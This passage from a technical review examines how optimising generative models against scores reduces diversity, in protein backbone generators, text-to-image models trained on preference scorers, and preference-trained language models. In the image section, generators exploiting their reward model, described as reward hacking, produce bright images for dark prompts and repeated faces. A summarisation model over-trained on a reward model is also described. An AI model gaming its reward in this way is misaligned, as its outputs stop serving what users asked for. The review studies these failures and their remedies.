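| FoldFlow-SFM | 69% | 91% | 1% | 8% |
| FoldFlow-OT | 82% | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| FrameFlow | 85% | 56% | 20% | 24% |
| RFdiffusion | 89% | 58% | 24% | 18% |
| GAFL | 88% | 53% | 25% | 22% |

All six generators overproduced helices, but only the two FoldFlow models produced almost no sheets. In RFdiffusion and GAFL, the extra helices replaced loops. Averages can miss a problem that affects only some proteins. For example, among proteins shorter than 150 residues, RFdiffusion produced too many that were purely helical.

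The table covers only backbones that passed the test, so it reflects both what the generators tend to make and what the test passes. In *SPID*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give shares for all outputs, including failures. They trained faster copies of Proteína, which normally takes 400 steps to generate a backbone. A copy that worked in a single step produced 75% helix and 0.1% sheet, but only 2 of its 500 backbones passed. A generator can therefore overproduce helices without scoring well.

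### Possible causes

Network design seems to matter a little. FrameDiff, FoldFlow and FrameFlow all use invariant point attention, a component from the structure predictor AlphaFold2, but their helix shares range from 53% to 91%. GAFL extends this component to represent lines and planes as well as points. GAFL and FrameFlow were trained on the same data and have similar helix shares, but GAFL achieved higher designability among versions with relatively little helix, so a better network can ease the trade-off.

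The training data cannot explain the whole surplus of helix, because GAFL's outputs contain more helix than the natural proteins it was trained on. The data may still contribute, for example because the training set excluded proteins with more than half their residues in loops.

The sampling procedure has a much larger effect. Proteína starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step, adding a little fresh noise at each step. Protein designers usually reduce this fresh noise, because small geometric errors can make a whole backbone fail. Xie and colleagues varied the amount of fresh noise in a 16-step copy of Proteína and generated 500 backbones at each setting.

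| Noise scale | Designability | Helix | Sheet | Distinct groups among passing backbones | Distance from PDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 28% | 37% | 10% | 114 | 114 |
| 0.8 | 61% | 49% | 9% | 225 | 163 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 63% | 5% | 294 | 360 |
| 0.3 | 98% | 68% | 2% | 250 | 571 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 49% | 4% | 148 | 618 |

The last column is a Fréchet distance, which compares sets of protein structures much as FCD compares sets of molecules. When the noise scale was lowered from 1.0 to 0.3, designability more than tripled, sheet content fell by four-fifths and the distance from natural structures grew fivefold. The generator's parameters stayed the same, so this loss of diversity occurred without any training on the score.

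As the noise scale was lowered to about 0.5, the number of structurally distinct groups among passing backbones rose, because many more backbones passed. At very low noise, the pass rate and the helix share both fell. The helix share therefore follows the pass rate more closely than it follows the noise scale.

Xie and colleagues also copied Proteína with Diff-Instruct, which minimises a KL divergence instead of the objective used for their main generators. This 16-step generator had a designability of 65%, with 40% helix and 18% sheet. The main 16-step generator had half as much sheet at a similar designability (the 0.8 row above). The amount of sheet a generator produces at a given designability may therefore depend on how it was trained.

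None of these generators was trained on the refolding score, but the score can still influence which version researchers keep. *Generating Highly Designable Proteins with Geometric Algebra Flow Matching* examined 90 saved versions each of GAFL and FrameFlow from different points in training. Versions with more helix tended to have higher designability, so choosing the best-scoring version would tend to favour a helix-heavy one. To avoid this, the GAFL team selected the versions whose helix and sheet shares were closest to the training data, then chose the most designable of those. The same problem arises when choosing the noise scale. Designability alone would favour 0.3, but Xie and colleagues used 0.45 to preserve more diversity.

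### Optimising the refolding score

Kalaivanan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ESS-Flow*, steered a small version of Proteína by scRMSD without changing its parameters. Their method searches over the generator's starting noise and samples from the Gibbs target of KL-penalised training, with minus scRMSD as the reward. At the strongest setting, equivalent to $\beta=0.5$, designability for 100-residue backbones rose from 9.6% to 86.4%. Passing backbones became only slightly more alike, with their average TM-score (a measure of structural similarity on which 1 means identical) rising from 0.361 to 0.380.

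The mild pressure helps explain why so much variety survived. At this setting, if one backbone refolds 1 Å less accurately than another, its frequency relative to the other falls about sevenfold. That would make a difficult fold less common without eliminating it. Sampling from the target distribution also avoids the extra bias an optimiser can introduce while approaching it.

However, a stable TM-score does not guarantee that sheets were preserved. In the noise experiment by Xie and colleagues, sheets fell from 10% to 2% while average similarity rose only from 0.323 to 0.355. The main results of *ESS-Flow* do not include helix or sheet shares. In its experiment on drug-like molecules, the share of connected molecules that were unique fell from 100% to 40% under the strongest steering, yet average diversity fell only from 0.848 to 0.826.

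In *FestDPO*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) built 8,000 pairs of backbones, marked the one with the lower scRMSD in each pair as preferred, and trained a one-step generator on these preferences. Average scRMSD fell from 9.3 to 7.4 Å, and the average TM-score between outputs rose from 0.281 to 0.294, a small loss of diversity. But the average backbone was still far outside the 2 Å limit, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a generator learns to meet that limit reliably.

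*ProteinZero* trains a model that generates sequences for a fixed backbone. The model cannot replace sheets with helices, but its sequences can become less varied. Wang and colleagues trained it with GRPO, rewarding predicted stability and agreement between ESMFold's predicted structure and the target shape. They also used a KL penalty and a separate diversity term, which encourages the network to give the sequences in a batch different internal representations.

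For proteins of up to 150 residues, reward training with a diversity term raised the success rate from 84.5% to 90.1%, counting a protein as successful if it refolded within 2 Å and passed a stability check. Sequence diversity rose from 0.281 to 0.306. Without the diversity term, the success rate was almost the same, at 90.2%, but diversity fell to 0.268. For proteins of 150–300 residues, diversity started at 0.305 and rose to 0.331 with the term but fell to 0.281 without it. Reward training alone therefore reduced diversity modestly, and adding the term more than reversed this loss while barely lowering the success rate.

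When Wang and colleagues added the same kind of diversity measure to the reward instead, success on the shorter proteins fell to 78.7%, below that of the starting model. Rewarding differences between the letters of the sequences reduced it further, to 74.6%, probably because a sequence can differ from the others simply by being wrong.

### Bringing sheets back

Users can request sheets if the generator accepts fold labels. Proteína accepts labels from CATH, a database that classifies natural protein structures partly by their mix of helices and sheets. Xie and colleagues drew labels and lengths at the rates found in a large database of AlphaFold predictions. With these labels, the original 400-step generator's output changed from 64% helix and 5% sheet to 49% helix and 14% sheet, so it could still produce sheets that were rare in its default output. Designability fell from 94% to 85%, which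 suggests that the requested folds were harder to produce or harder for the test to detect, although the mix of lengths also changed.

Rewarding sheet content directly can increase it, but can also overshoot the natural level. In a separate run, Lee and colleagues preferred the backbone with more sheet in each pair. The sheet share rose from 15% to 30%, compared with 23% for natural proteins in the 2024 comparison, which used a different set of lengths. The average TM-score rose slightly, from 0.281 to 0.292. They optimised sheet content and scRMSD separately, so the results do not show whether a single generator can improve on both.

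Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, used a reward that favours a mixture. If $p_\alpha$, $p_\beta$ and $p_c$ are the shares of a backbone's residues in helices, sheets and loops, the reward is

$$r=\frac{e^{-1.2}\,(p_\alpha+2p_\beta+0.5p_c)}{1.2-H},$$

where $H=-\sum p\log p$ is the entropy of the three shares and is highest when they are equal. The double weight on $p_\beta$ favours sheets. Solving for the maximum gives about 33% helix, 36% sheet and 31% loop, so a generator that fully optimised this reward would produce far more sheet than the natural average.

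The reward also scores the variety within each backbone separately, so a generator could reach the maximum by giving every protein the same composition. Its outputs would then be less varied as a set, because they would lack the mostly helical and mostly sheet proteins found in nature.

Shin and colleagues applied this reward to the five-step generator from Xie and colleagues, which produced almost no sheets. Its average log-reward was −0.85. Choosing the best of 256 samples raised this only to −0.29, whereas a backbone with the average natural composition would score about 0.90. Suitable mixtures were evidently very rare in the generator's output. Direct training with Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for this type of generator, improved the reward only a little and reduced designability to zero. The reward did not depend on refolding, so it could rise with better composition even when the backbones'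 geometry was ruined.

Shin and colleagues got much better results by leaving the generator unchanged and training a second network to choose its input noise. This raised the average log-reward to 0.81 and preserved much more designability. However, the method can produce only structures that the original generator could make.

Rodriguez-Munoz, Daspit and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Dataloops*, improved the training data instead. They started with 90,250 structures predicted by AlphaFold, some with low confidence. They treated the low-confidence structures as noisy data because discarding them can reduce diversity. They then used a trained generator to clean these structures partially, and trained again on the result. One round increased diversity by 14.3% and reduced designability by only 0.2%. The diversity figure measures overall structural variety, so it does not show how much of the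 gain came from beta sheets.

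## Images scored by learned preference models

Picture quality depends on the viewer, so developers of text-to-image generators use reward models trained on people's choices between pictures. Generators trained on these models' scores often drift towards one glossy, brightly lit style.

### How the training works

HPS-v2.1 (Human Preference Score), a typical scorer, is a version of CLIP trained on people's choices between images. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn an image and a caption into lists of numbers called embeddings. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, so it is highest when they point the same way. PickScore and ImageReward were trained on other collections of people's choices. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates beauty from the image alone.

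The generators are diffusion models or the closely related flow models, which turn random noise into an image over a few dozen steps. At each step, the network predicts a slightly cleaner image from the current image $x_t$ and the prompt $c$, and the sampler adds some fresh noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_{t-1}=\mu_\theta(x_t,c)+s_t\,\epsilon .$$

In Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, the noise makes each step a random draw with a known probability, so GRPO can treat steps as it treats the tokens of a text. The scorer rates only the finished images, and each image's GRPO weight applies to every step that produced it.

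*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) introduced a more direct method, DRaFT. Because the scorer is a neural network, a program can calculate which small changes to the pixels would raise the score and pass that information back to the generator.

### Why dropout did not help

DRaFT's developers blamed collapse on flaws in the reward models. They tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the scoring network during training, so that the generator cannot rely on any one flaw. The images still collapsed. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, explain why. If $r_m$ is the score under dropout pattern $m$, training maximises the average

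$$\bar r(x)=\mathbb{E}_m[r_m(x)],$$

which is just another fixed score. If one image has the highest average, the best generator under this objective produces only that image. Dropout may change which image wins, but it gives the generator no reason to keep the others.

A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from its pretrained version, but Jena and colleagues found the penalty's strength hard to set. Stable Diffusion XL produced good images at a strength of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that strength and did best at 0.1. Each setting took 32 GPU-hours to test.

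Annealed Importance Guidance blends the starting and trained networks as it generates an image. The starting network controls the early steps, which determine the broad content, and the trained network gradually takes over for the fine detail. In a study with 36 participants and more than 1,500 votes, people preferred its images to DRaFT's for both diversity and quality.

### Preference mode collapse

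Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, use the term preference mode collapse for convergence on a narrow set of high-scoring images. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open-weights image model, with HPS-v2.1 as the reward. After training with DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO, the model drew nearly the same face for people the prompts described differently. When a prompt asked for a very dark picture of a room, both versions made a bright one.

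Chen and colleagues class both failures as reward hacking, though the repeated faces are closer to diversity collapse.

To measure the loss, they built DivGenBench, a benchmark of 3,200 prompts, with 800 for each of four kinds of variety:

- Identity prompts ask for portraits of people of different ages, ethnicities and features. The measure is the average similarity between face embeddings, so lower is better.
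- Style prompts name one of 27 art styles. The measure estimates how much of a collection of real paintings the generated images come close to, relative to a second set of real paintings.
- Layout prompts ask for two to five objects. A detector finds the objects, and the measure is one minus the average overlap of their positions across images for the same prompt.
- Tonal prompts specify brightness, contrast or saturation. The measure adds up how widely each of these varies across the images.

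Most of these prompts state what should vary, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a generator can still produce a range of images on request. Only the layout measure compares images made from the same prompt.

Flow-GRPO raised the HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367 but cut style coverage by three-quarters. The aesthetic score also fell, from 6.42 to 5.89, and the score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, fell from 0.663 to 0.517.

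### Correcting the direction of the score

Chen and colleagues found that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt for an overly glossy image lowered the image's HPS-v2.1 score to a level closer to human judgement. Their remedy, Directional Decoupling Alignment, builds on this by learning a correction to the prompt's embedding instead of searching for suitable words.

First, they freeze the generator and introduce a single adjustable vector $b$. For each prompt embedding $e$, they compute

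$$e_+=\mathrm{norm}(e+b),\qquad e_-=\mathrm{norm}(e-b),\qquad \tilde e=e_-+1.5\,(e_+-e_-),$$

where "norm" rescales a vector to length 1. They then score the generator's images against $\tilde e$ instead of $e$, and adjust $b$ for 3,000 steps to make these scores as high as possible. Finally, they freeze $b$ and train the generator on the corrected score for just 20 steps.

Apart from the rescaling, $\tilde e$ equals $e+2b$, so the method adds the same shift to every prompt. Chen and colleagues support the correction with experiments but do not derive why it works. One likely reason is that $b$ is learned from the starting model's images, so it moves each prompt towards their typical appearance. The corrected score would then favour images that still look like the starting model's.

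| Generator | HPS-v2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX (starting model) | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Directional Decoupling | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with the correction | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

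Directional Decoupling beat the starting model on all four measures of variety. When 20 evaluators chose among images from five generators, they picked Directional Decoupling's images 48.2% of the time.

The comparison with DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO is uneven because Chen and colleagues trained those generators for only 300 steps. The last row is a better test, since it uses DanceGRPO's original settings and changes only the score. Variety recovered there too, so the short training run cannot fully explain the difference in variety. But the corrected run kept less than a fifth of DanceGRPO's gain on HPS-v2.1, though losing the rest did no harm if the gain mostly reflected gloss.

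### When a kind of image stops appearing

Correcting the score leaves open why a KL penalty protects variety so poorly. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, trace part of the problem to the way training estimates the penalty. Each update follows the slope

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\!\left[\nabla\log\pi(x)\left(r(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right)\right].$$

The average covers only images that the current generator $\pi$ produces. Suppose it has stopped making dim, black-and-white portraits. None appear in the batch, so neither the score nor the penalty can directly raise their probability. The penalty still discourages images that have become too common, but nothing steers the freed probability towards the missing portraits. The penalty's Gibbs target can also be narrow, which is a separate problem.

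Their method, DRIFT (Diversity-Incentivized Reinforcement Fine-Tuning), intervenes at three points in training.

For each prompt, DRIFT generates twice as many images as the update needs. It finds the image closest to its neighbours, trains on that image and those neighbours, and discards the rest. The aim is to remove extreme scores, which would otherwise narrow the generator's output too quickly, although discarding unusual images also prevents them from gaining in that update. At equal reward, these batches gave 9–31% more diversity than batches chosen for widely spread scores.

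DRIFT also adds random noise to the prompt's embedding during training, with more noise in the early denoising steps, where it can change the image's overall composition. This raised diversity by 3–15% at equal reward. Adding the noise only when generating the final images had no noticeable benefit.

The last change gives each image a reward bonus for differing from the others in its group, as measured by DreamSim, a perceptual similarity model. DRIFT caps the bonus because a broken image can also be unusual. It calculates separate GRPO weights for the bonus and the preference score, then adds the weights.

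Liu and colleagues claim to prove that the bonus leaves the optimal generator unchanged. Their own derivation contradicts this, because the bonuses along an image's path add up to a term for the diversity of the finished image. A generator that maximises the total may therefore have a lower preference score but produce more varied images. This is a strength of the method, since the original objective did not reward variety.

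The results below are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on PickScore, with the reward rescaled from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of the starting model's range of images that the trained model still covers, and the Vendi score estimates the number of distinct images.

| Generator | Reward | DreamSim diversity | Recall | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.27 | 0.748 | 1.00 | 79.0 |
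| GRPO | 0.59 | 0.380 | 0.20 | 36.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.55 | 0.415 | 0.29 | 43.7 |
| DRIFT | 0.92 | 0.570 | 0.30 | 44.9 |

DRIFT's advantage over the KL penalty is large on DreamSim, which it trained on, but small on recall and the Vendi score. Most clearly, it achieved a much higher reward at about the same variety. Its recall also fell by 70%, though recall can fall when images change without becoming more alike. For example, CADS, a sampling method that raised DreamSim diversity above the starting model's, had a recall of only 0.66.

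### Random steps that lead to the same image

An entropy bonus may have prevented collapse in the molecule experiments, but the usual version doesn't help image generators of this type. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, point out that the noise schedule fixes $s_t$, the size of the random part of each step, and training can change only the predicted image $\mu_\theta$. Each step therefore stays as random as before, even if all the paths now lead to similar pictures.

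Tan and colleagues trained FLUX on PickScore and measured diversity as the average distance between images made from the same prompt, using embeddings from the vision network DINO. Flow-GRPO raised PickScore from 0.226 to 0.243 and cut diversity from 0.70 to 0.54. With the usual entropy bonus, diversity was 0.53. A KL penalty kept diversity at 0.61, but PickScore reached only 0.233. The penalised run therefore had 41% of the gain in score and 56% of the loss in diversity.

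They then measured entropy in the embeddings of a vision network, which reflect differences in pose or setting more than small changes to pixels. Adding this entropy to the reward with a moderate weight gave a PickScore of 0.240 and a diversity of 0.66. Doubling the weight lowered PickScore to 0.235 and raised diversity to 0.78, above the starting model's.

Other work restricts which part of the generator can change. In *Do Less, Achieve More*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) skip two sets of denoising steps during training: the early ones, when the image has little structure, and the last ones, when the score has stopped improving. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method took 5.4 hours instead of 13.2 to reach a PickScore of 22, and it kept more variety. Shin and colleagues applied their trained noise selector to image generators with one to four steps. With four steps, Flow-GRPO raised the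 target scores but severely reduced variety and prompt fidelity, both of which the noise selector preserved better.

### Whether the favoured images are easier to produce

The evidence supports only the claim that trained generators move towards whatever the scorer favours. It does not show that the favoured images are simpler or easier to produce, and some measurements suggest the opposite.

The most direct measurements come from Yan and colleagues, who reported spectral entropy, a measure of how richly an image mixes coarse and fine patterns. Training on PickScore with DDPO, an early reward-training method, raised spectral entropy from 11.26 to 11.74 but lowered the Inception score, which combines clarity with variety, from 23.79 to 20.01. The images became more detailed but less varied as a set. Higher spectral entropy need not mean a more demanding scene, since DDPO tended to produce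 collage-like pictures. Four methods with smaller PickScore gains had slightly lower spectral entropy than the starting model, at 11.02–11.23.

Whether images become simpler or more detailed also depends on the score. When the DRaFT team rewarded images for losing little under JPEG compression, the generator produced plain backgrounds and smooth objects, which compress well. In *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), giving more weight to an aesthetic reward produced more detailed and less compressible images. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of image repair, found that HPSv2 favours bright lighting, vivid colours and complex compositions with rich detail. According to *Reward Score Matching* (2026), GenEval used as a reward instead favours simple, unambiguous images that its object detector can recognise.

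Object counts don't show a general trend towards simpler images either. In *DPOK* (2023), a generator trained on ImageReward drew more wolves for the prompt "Four wolves in the park", bringing the count closer to four. This was a small test on individual prompts, and DivGenBench does not report whether trained generators draw fewer objects overall.

The fall in GenEval scores after training on HPS-v2.1 is the best evidence for a loss of difficult images, since placing several requested objects correctly is hard. Such a loss would resemble adversarial image models leaving people out of church scenes. However, when Chen and colleagues added a CLIP prompt-matching score to the reward, Flow-GRPO's GenEval score recovered from 0.517 to 0.636, close to the starting model's 0.663. The generator could evidently still learn to make most of those scenes when the reward gave them enough weight.

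Tests of the scorers show biases unrelated to how hard an image is to produce. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that preference models favour attractive faces, though ImageReward does so less than the others. *Position* (2025) compared professional photographs that deliberately break the rules of beauty with clean generated images. HPSv3, a later version of HPS, scored the clean images higher even when the prompt asked for the unattractive style. Training passes such biases on to the generator. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training on one score tended to improve related scores and worsen scores for other qualities.

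Ease of production is also harder to define for images than for text or CAD programs. A diffusion model normally takes the same number of steps to draw an empty sky as a crowded market, so detail adds no length or computation. Probability under the starting model is also a poor measure of ease. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the individual images to which diffusion models give the highest probability density, and found blurry pictures and cartoons with little detail. If reward training simply favoured the most probable individual images, it should produce pictures like these rather than glossy portraits.

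A style can be common even when each detailed picture in it is improbable, so glossy portraits may have had an advantage from already being common in the starting model's output. None of these experiments tests this by comparing two styles that earn the same score but differ in how often the starting model produces them.

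## Language models trained on human preferences

Developers usually turn a language model into an assistant in stages. The base model has only learned to continue existing text. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training then makes it more likely to give the kinds of answer people choose. Two methods of preference training are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model on a reward model's scores, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it directly on pairs of answers where one was preferred.

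Researchers can check more directly with text than with images whether people prefer outputs that were already likely, because a base language model assigns an exact probability to every possible answer.

### A forum post and its correction

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from Conjecture, gave an early description of the problem in text-davinci-002, OpenAI's instruction-following model. When asked "Are bugs real?", the model replied almost every time that there is no one answer, and it often gave the next token a probability above 99%. Its base model, davinci, gave varied replies. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

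Raising the sampling temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the next token, did not restore the variety. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers about bugs barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense without first becoming usefully different. Editing an answer partway through often made little difference either. After one odd sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, the model still ended with exactly the same sentence.

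The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Its author later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on the model, text-davinci-002, and added a correction. According to a later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to imitate samples that humans rated highly. The later post found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, and some cases in which RLHF models were less predictable than base models.

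The correction does not rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse. *Mysteries of mode collapse* also describes a summarisation model that OpenAI trained for too long against a reward model. Its summaries followed one template and repeated misspellings such as "postponees".

### Comparing supervised and reward training

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured each training stage separately in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2024, first released in 2023). They first used supervised training on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to teach LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, to summarise posts. They then trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons and applied RLHF with a KL penalty. To compare this with a method that uses the reward model without changing the generator, they drew 16 summaries at a time from the supervised model and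 kept the one with the highest score.

The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured diversity in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second compares sentence embeddings, which reflect meaning. The third uses another model to find pairs of sentences that contradict or imply each other. RLHF summaries were much less varied than supervised ones on the first two measures, but the third showed no meaningful difference.

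Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, taking one from each. The RLHF summaries were still slightly more alike, which suggests that the model writes in a similar style whatever the input. Using the reward model to choose the best of 16 samples did not have this effect on the first two measures, so the reward model's preferences alone do not explain it. However, choosing from 16 samples probably optimises for reward much less strongly than a full training run.

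The RLHF model also wrote better summaries, according to GPT-4, both of Reddit posts and of news articles, which it was not trained on. Strengthening the KL penalty reduced this advantage and made the summaries of each post less varied. A strong enough penalty would leave the supervised model unchanged, so diversity must eventually recover as the penalty grows, but none of the settings tested offered a good compromise between quality and diversity.

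Smaller tests with OPT, another family of models, showed the same trends at several sizes. Initial tests on general instructions found no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures work better on short outputs. The main comparison starts from the supervised model, so it cannot show how much diversity supervised training had already removed.

### Why raters may favour familiar text

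Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that the human judgements are part of the problem. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar things and to trust text that is easy to read. Raters choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore pick the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias.

Their model represents typicality by an answer's probability under the base model, $\pi_0(y)$. The score a reward model learns is then

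$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real quality and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this score into the Gibbs target of KL-penalised training gives

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\,e^{\alpha\log\pi_0(y)/\beta}=\pi_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

The last exponential in the middle expression is $\pi_0(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, so the exponent rises from 1 to $\gamma$. Among equally good answers, the target is the base model's distribution raised to a power greater than 1. Weakening the KL penalty increases this power, as does strengthening the bias. If one answer starts out 100 times as likely as another, unbiased scores leave the ratio at 100:1. The ratio becomes 10,000:1 when $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, and 1,000,000:1 when $\alpha$ equals $2\beta$.

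To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

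These figures are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size. The derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but the estimates use the average per token. For answers of $L$ tokens, a per-token bias gives an exponent of $1+\alpha/(\beta L)$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, the original formula gives 6.7, while the per-token version gives 1.03 for an answer of 200 tokens. Equally correct answers can also differ in clarity or completeness. If clearer answers tend to be more probable, some of the measured bias is a reasonable preference for better writing.

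Typicality bias also does not fit every case of collapse. It predicts that a model will exaggerate its base model's most likely outputs, but when asked for a random number, text-davinci-002 most often gave 97, while davinci most often gave 42. The theory also predicts that training raises the base model's distribution to a power, which is what lowering the temperature does. Raising the temperature should therefore roughly reverse the collapse, but for text-davinci-002 it did not. That model was not trained with RLHF, so these observations do not refute the theory, but they show that human-rated data can narrow a model in other ways.

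### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues' remedy requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one joke. A collapsed model still gives its most typical reply, but the most typical reply to this request is a varied list. The user can adjust the variety by asking only for answers with a probability below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

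With an ordinary prompt, all three published stories that begin "Without a goodbye," continue with a woman named Elara vanishing and her side of the bed being cold. The stories produced with verbalized sampling are about an email from a childhood friend, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

The method raised an embedding-based measure of diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 on poems, stories and jokes. Human raters also scored pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

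| Task | One answer per request | Five answers | Five answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a plain list achieved nearly all of the gain in diversity for jokes, but asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, and the complicated prompt lowered the quality of the smaller models' output more.

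The extra variety can help train other models. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics problems with each prompting method, then fine-tuned smaller models on the results. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems requested one at a time, but rose to 34.3% with plain lists and 36.1% with verbalized sampling.

Plainly asking a model for many answers sometimes works better than verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested simple questions that have many correct answers. When allowed up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 77.6% of the possible ones with the original verbalized-sampling prompt and 92.8% with a plain request for all the answers. For Llama 8B, the figures were 89.3% and 92.4%.

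### Choosing rare answers as training examples

Prompting leaves the collapsed model as it is. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO), from Lanchantin and colleagues, changes the training pairs instead. Ordinary DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring answer in a batch with the lowest-scoring one. DivPO chooses its pairs as follows:

1. The model writes a batch of answers to one prompt, and a reward model scores them.
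2. A threshold $\rho$ defines a good group and a poor group. If scores run from 0 to 10 and $\rho$ is 30%, answers scoring at least 7 are good and those scoring 3 or less are poor.
3. The most unusual good answer becomes the preferred example, and the most ordinary poor answer becomes the rejected one.
4. The usual DPO update raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

An answer can count as unusual if the model assigns it a low probability, if it contains words that are rare in its group, or if another language model judges it to be unusual. At $\rho=0$ the method is the same as ordinary DPO.

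The task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often named people Astrid required a first name, a city of birth and an occupation for each invented person, in a strict format. All correctly formatted answers counted as equally good, so DivPO favoured rare valid answers over common ones. The researchers drew 10,000 answers from each model and divided the number of distinct names, cities and occupations by the number of valid answers.

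| Model | Distinct details, average | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| Llama after online DPO | 8.5% | 99.99% |
| Llama after online DivPO | 54.1% | 99.8% |

In the online versions, the model keeps producing new training answers as it learns. This made ordinary DPO's answers less varied, because each update also reduced the variety of the next batch of training answers. The original model's 24.1% overstates its diversity, because fewer than half its answers were valid, and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats.

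In a second test, models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, but its reward-model score was 6.4% lower. Both its diversity and its score were higher than the original model's.

The gains were smaller when Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model turn these words into full stories. Sets of 16 stories contained an average of 766 distinct words when the word lists came from the original model, 708 when they came from the DPO model and 814 when they came from the DivPO model, with similar quality scores. Because the original model wrote all the stories, the test shows that more varied word lists lead to somewhat more varied stories, but not that DivPO taught a model to write varied stories itself.

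### Matching preferences instead of maximising them

Another approach changes the objective. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A reward model that exactly reproduces this split scores the first answer only 0.04 higher, but a generator trained only for reward would still give that answer every time. With a KL penalty of 0.01 and equal starting probabilities, it would give that answer 98% of the time.

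Their alternative, preference matching, aims for a generator that gives the two answers 51% and 49% of the time. They prove that this requires replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log\pi(y)$, whose average is the entropy of the generator's distribution. The target becomes

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(y')}},$$

which no longer contains the starting probabilities. If the scores themselves have a typicality bias, the generator inherits it, but the exponent on $\pi_0$ falls from $1+\alpha/\beta$ to $\alpha$.

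The plain version failed on OPT-1.3B, which produced unreadable text. Xiao and colleagues suggest this happened because meaningless strings vastly outnumber meaningful ones and the reward model does not score the meaningless ones low enough. A modified version applies the entropy bonus only to text that resembles natural language and heavily penalises the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, it reduced the divergence between the generator's distribution and the reward model's preferences by 41% on OPT-1.3B and 29% on Llama-2-7B. These figures measure agreement with a reward model, which may not match people's opinions.

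### Different words, same story

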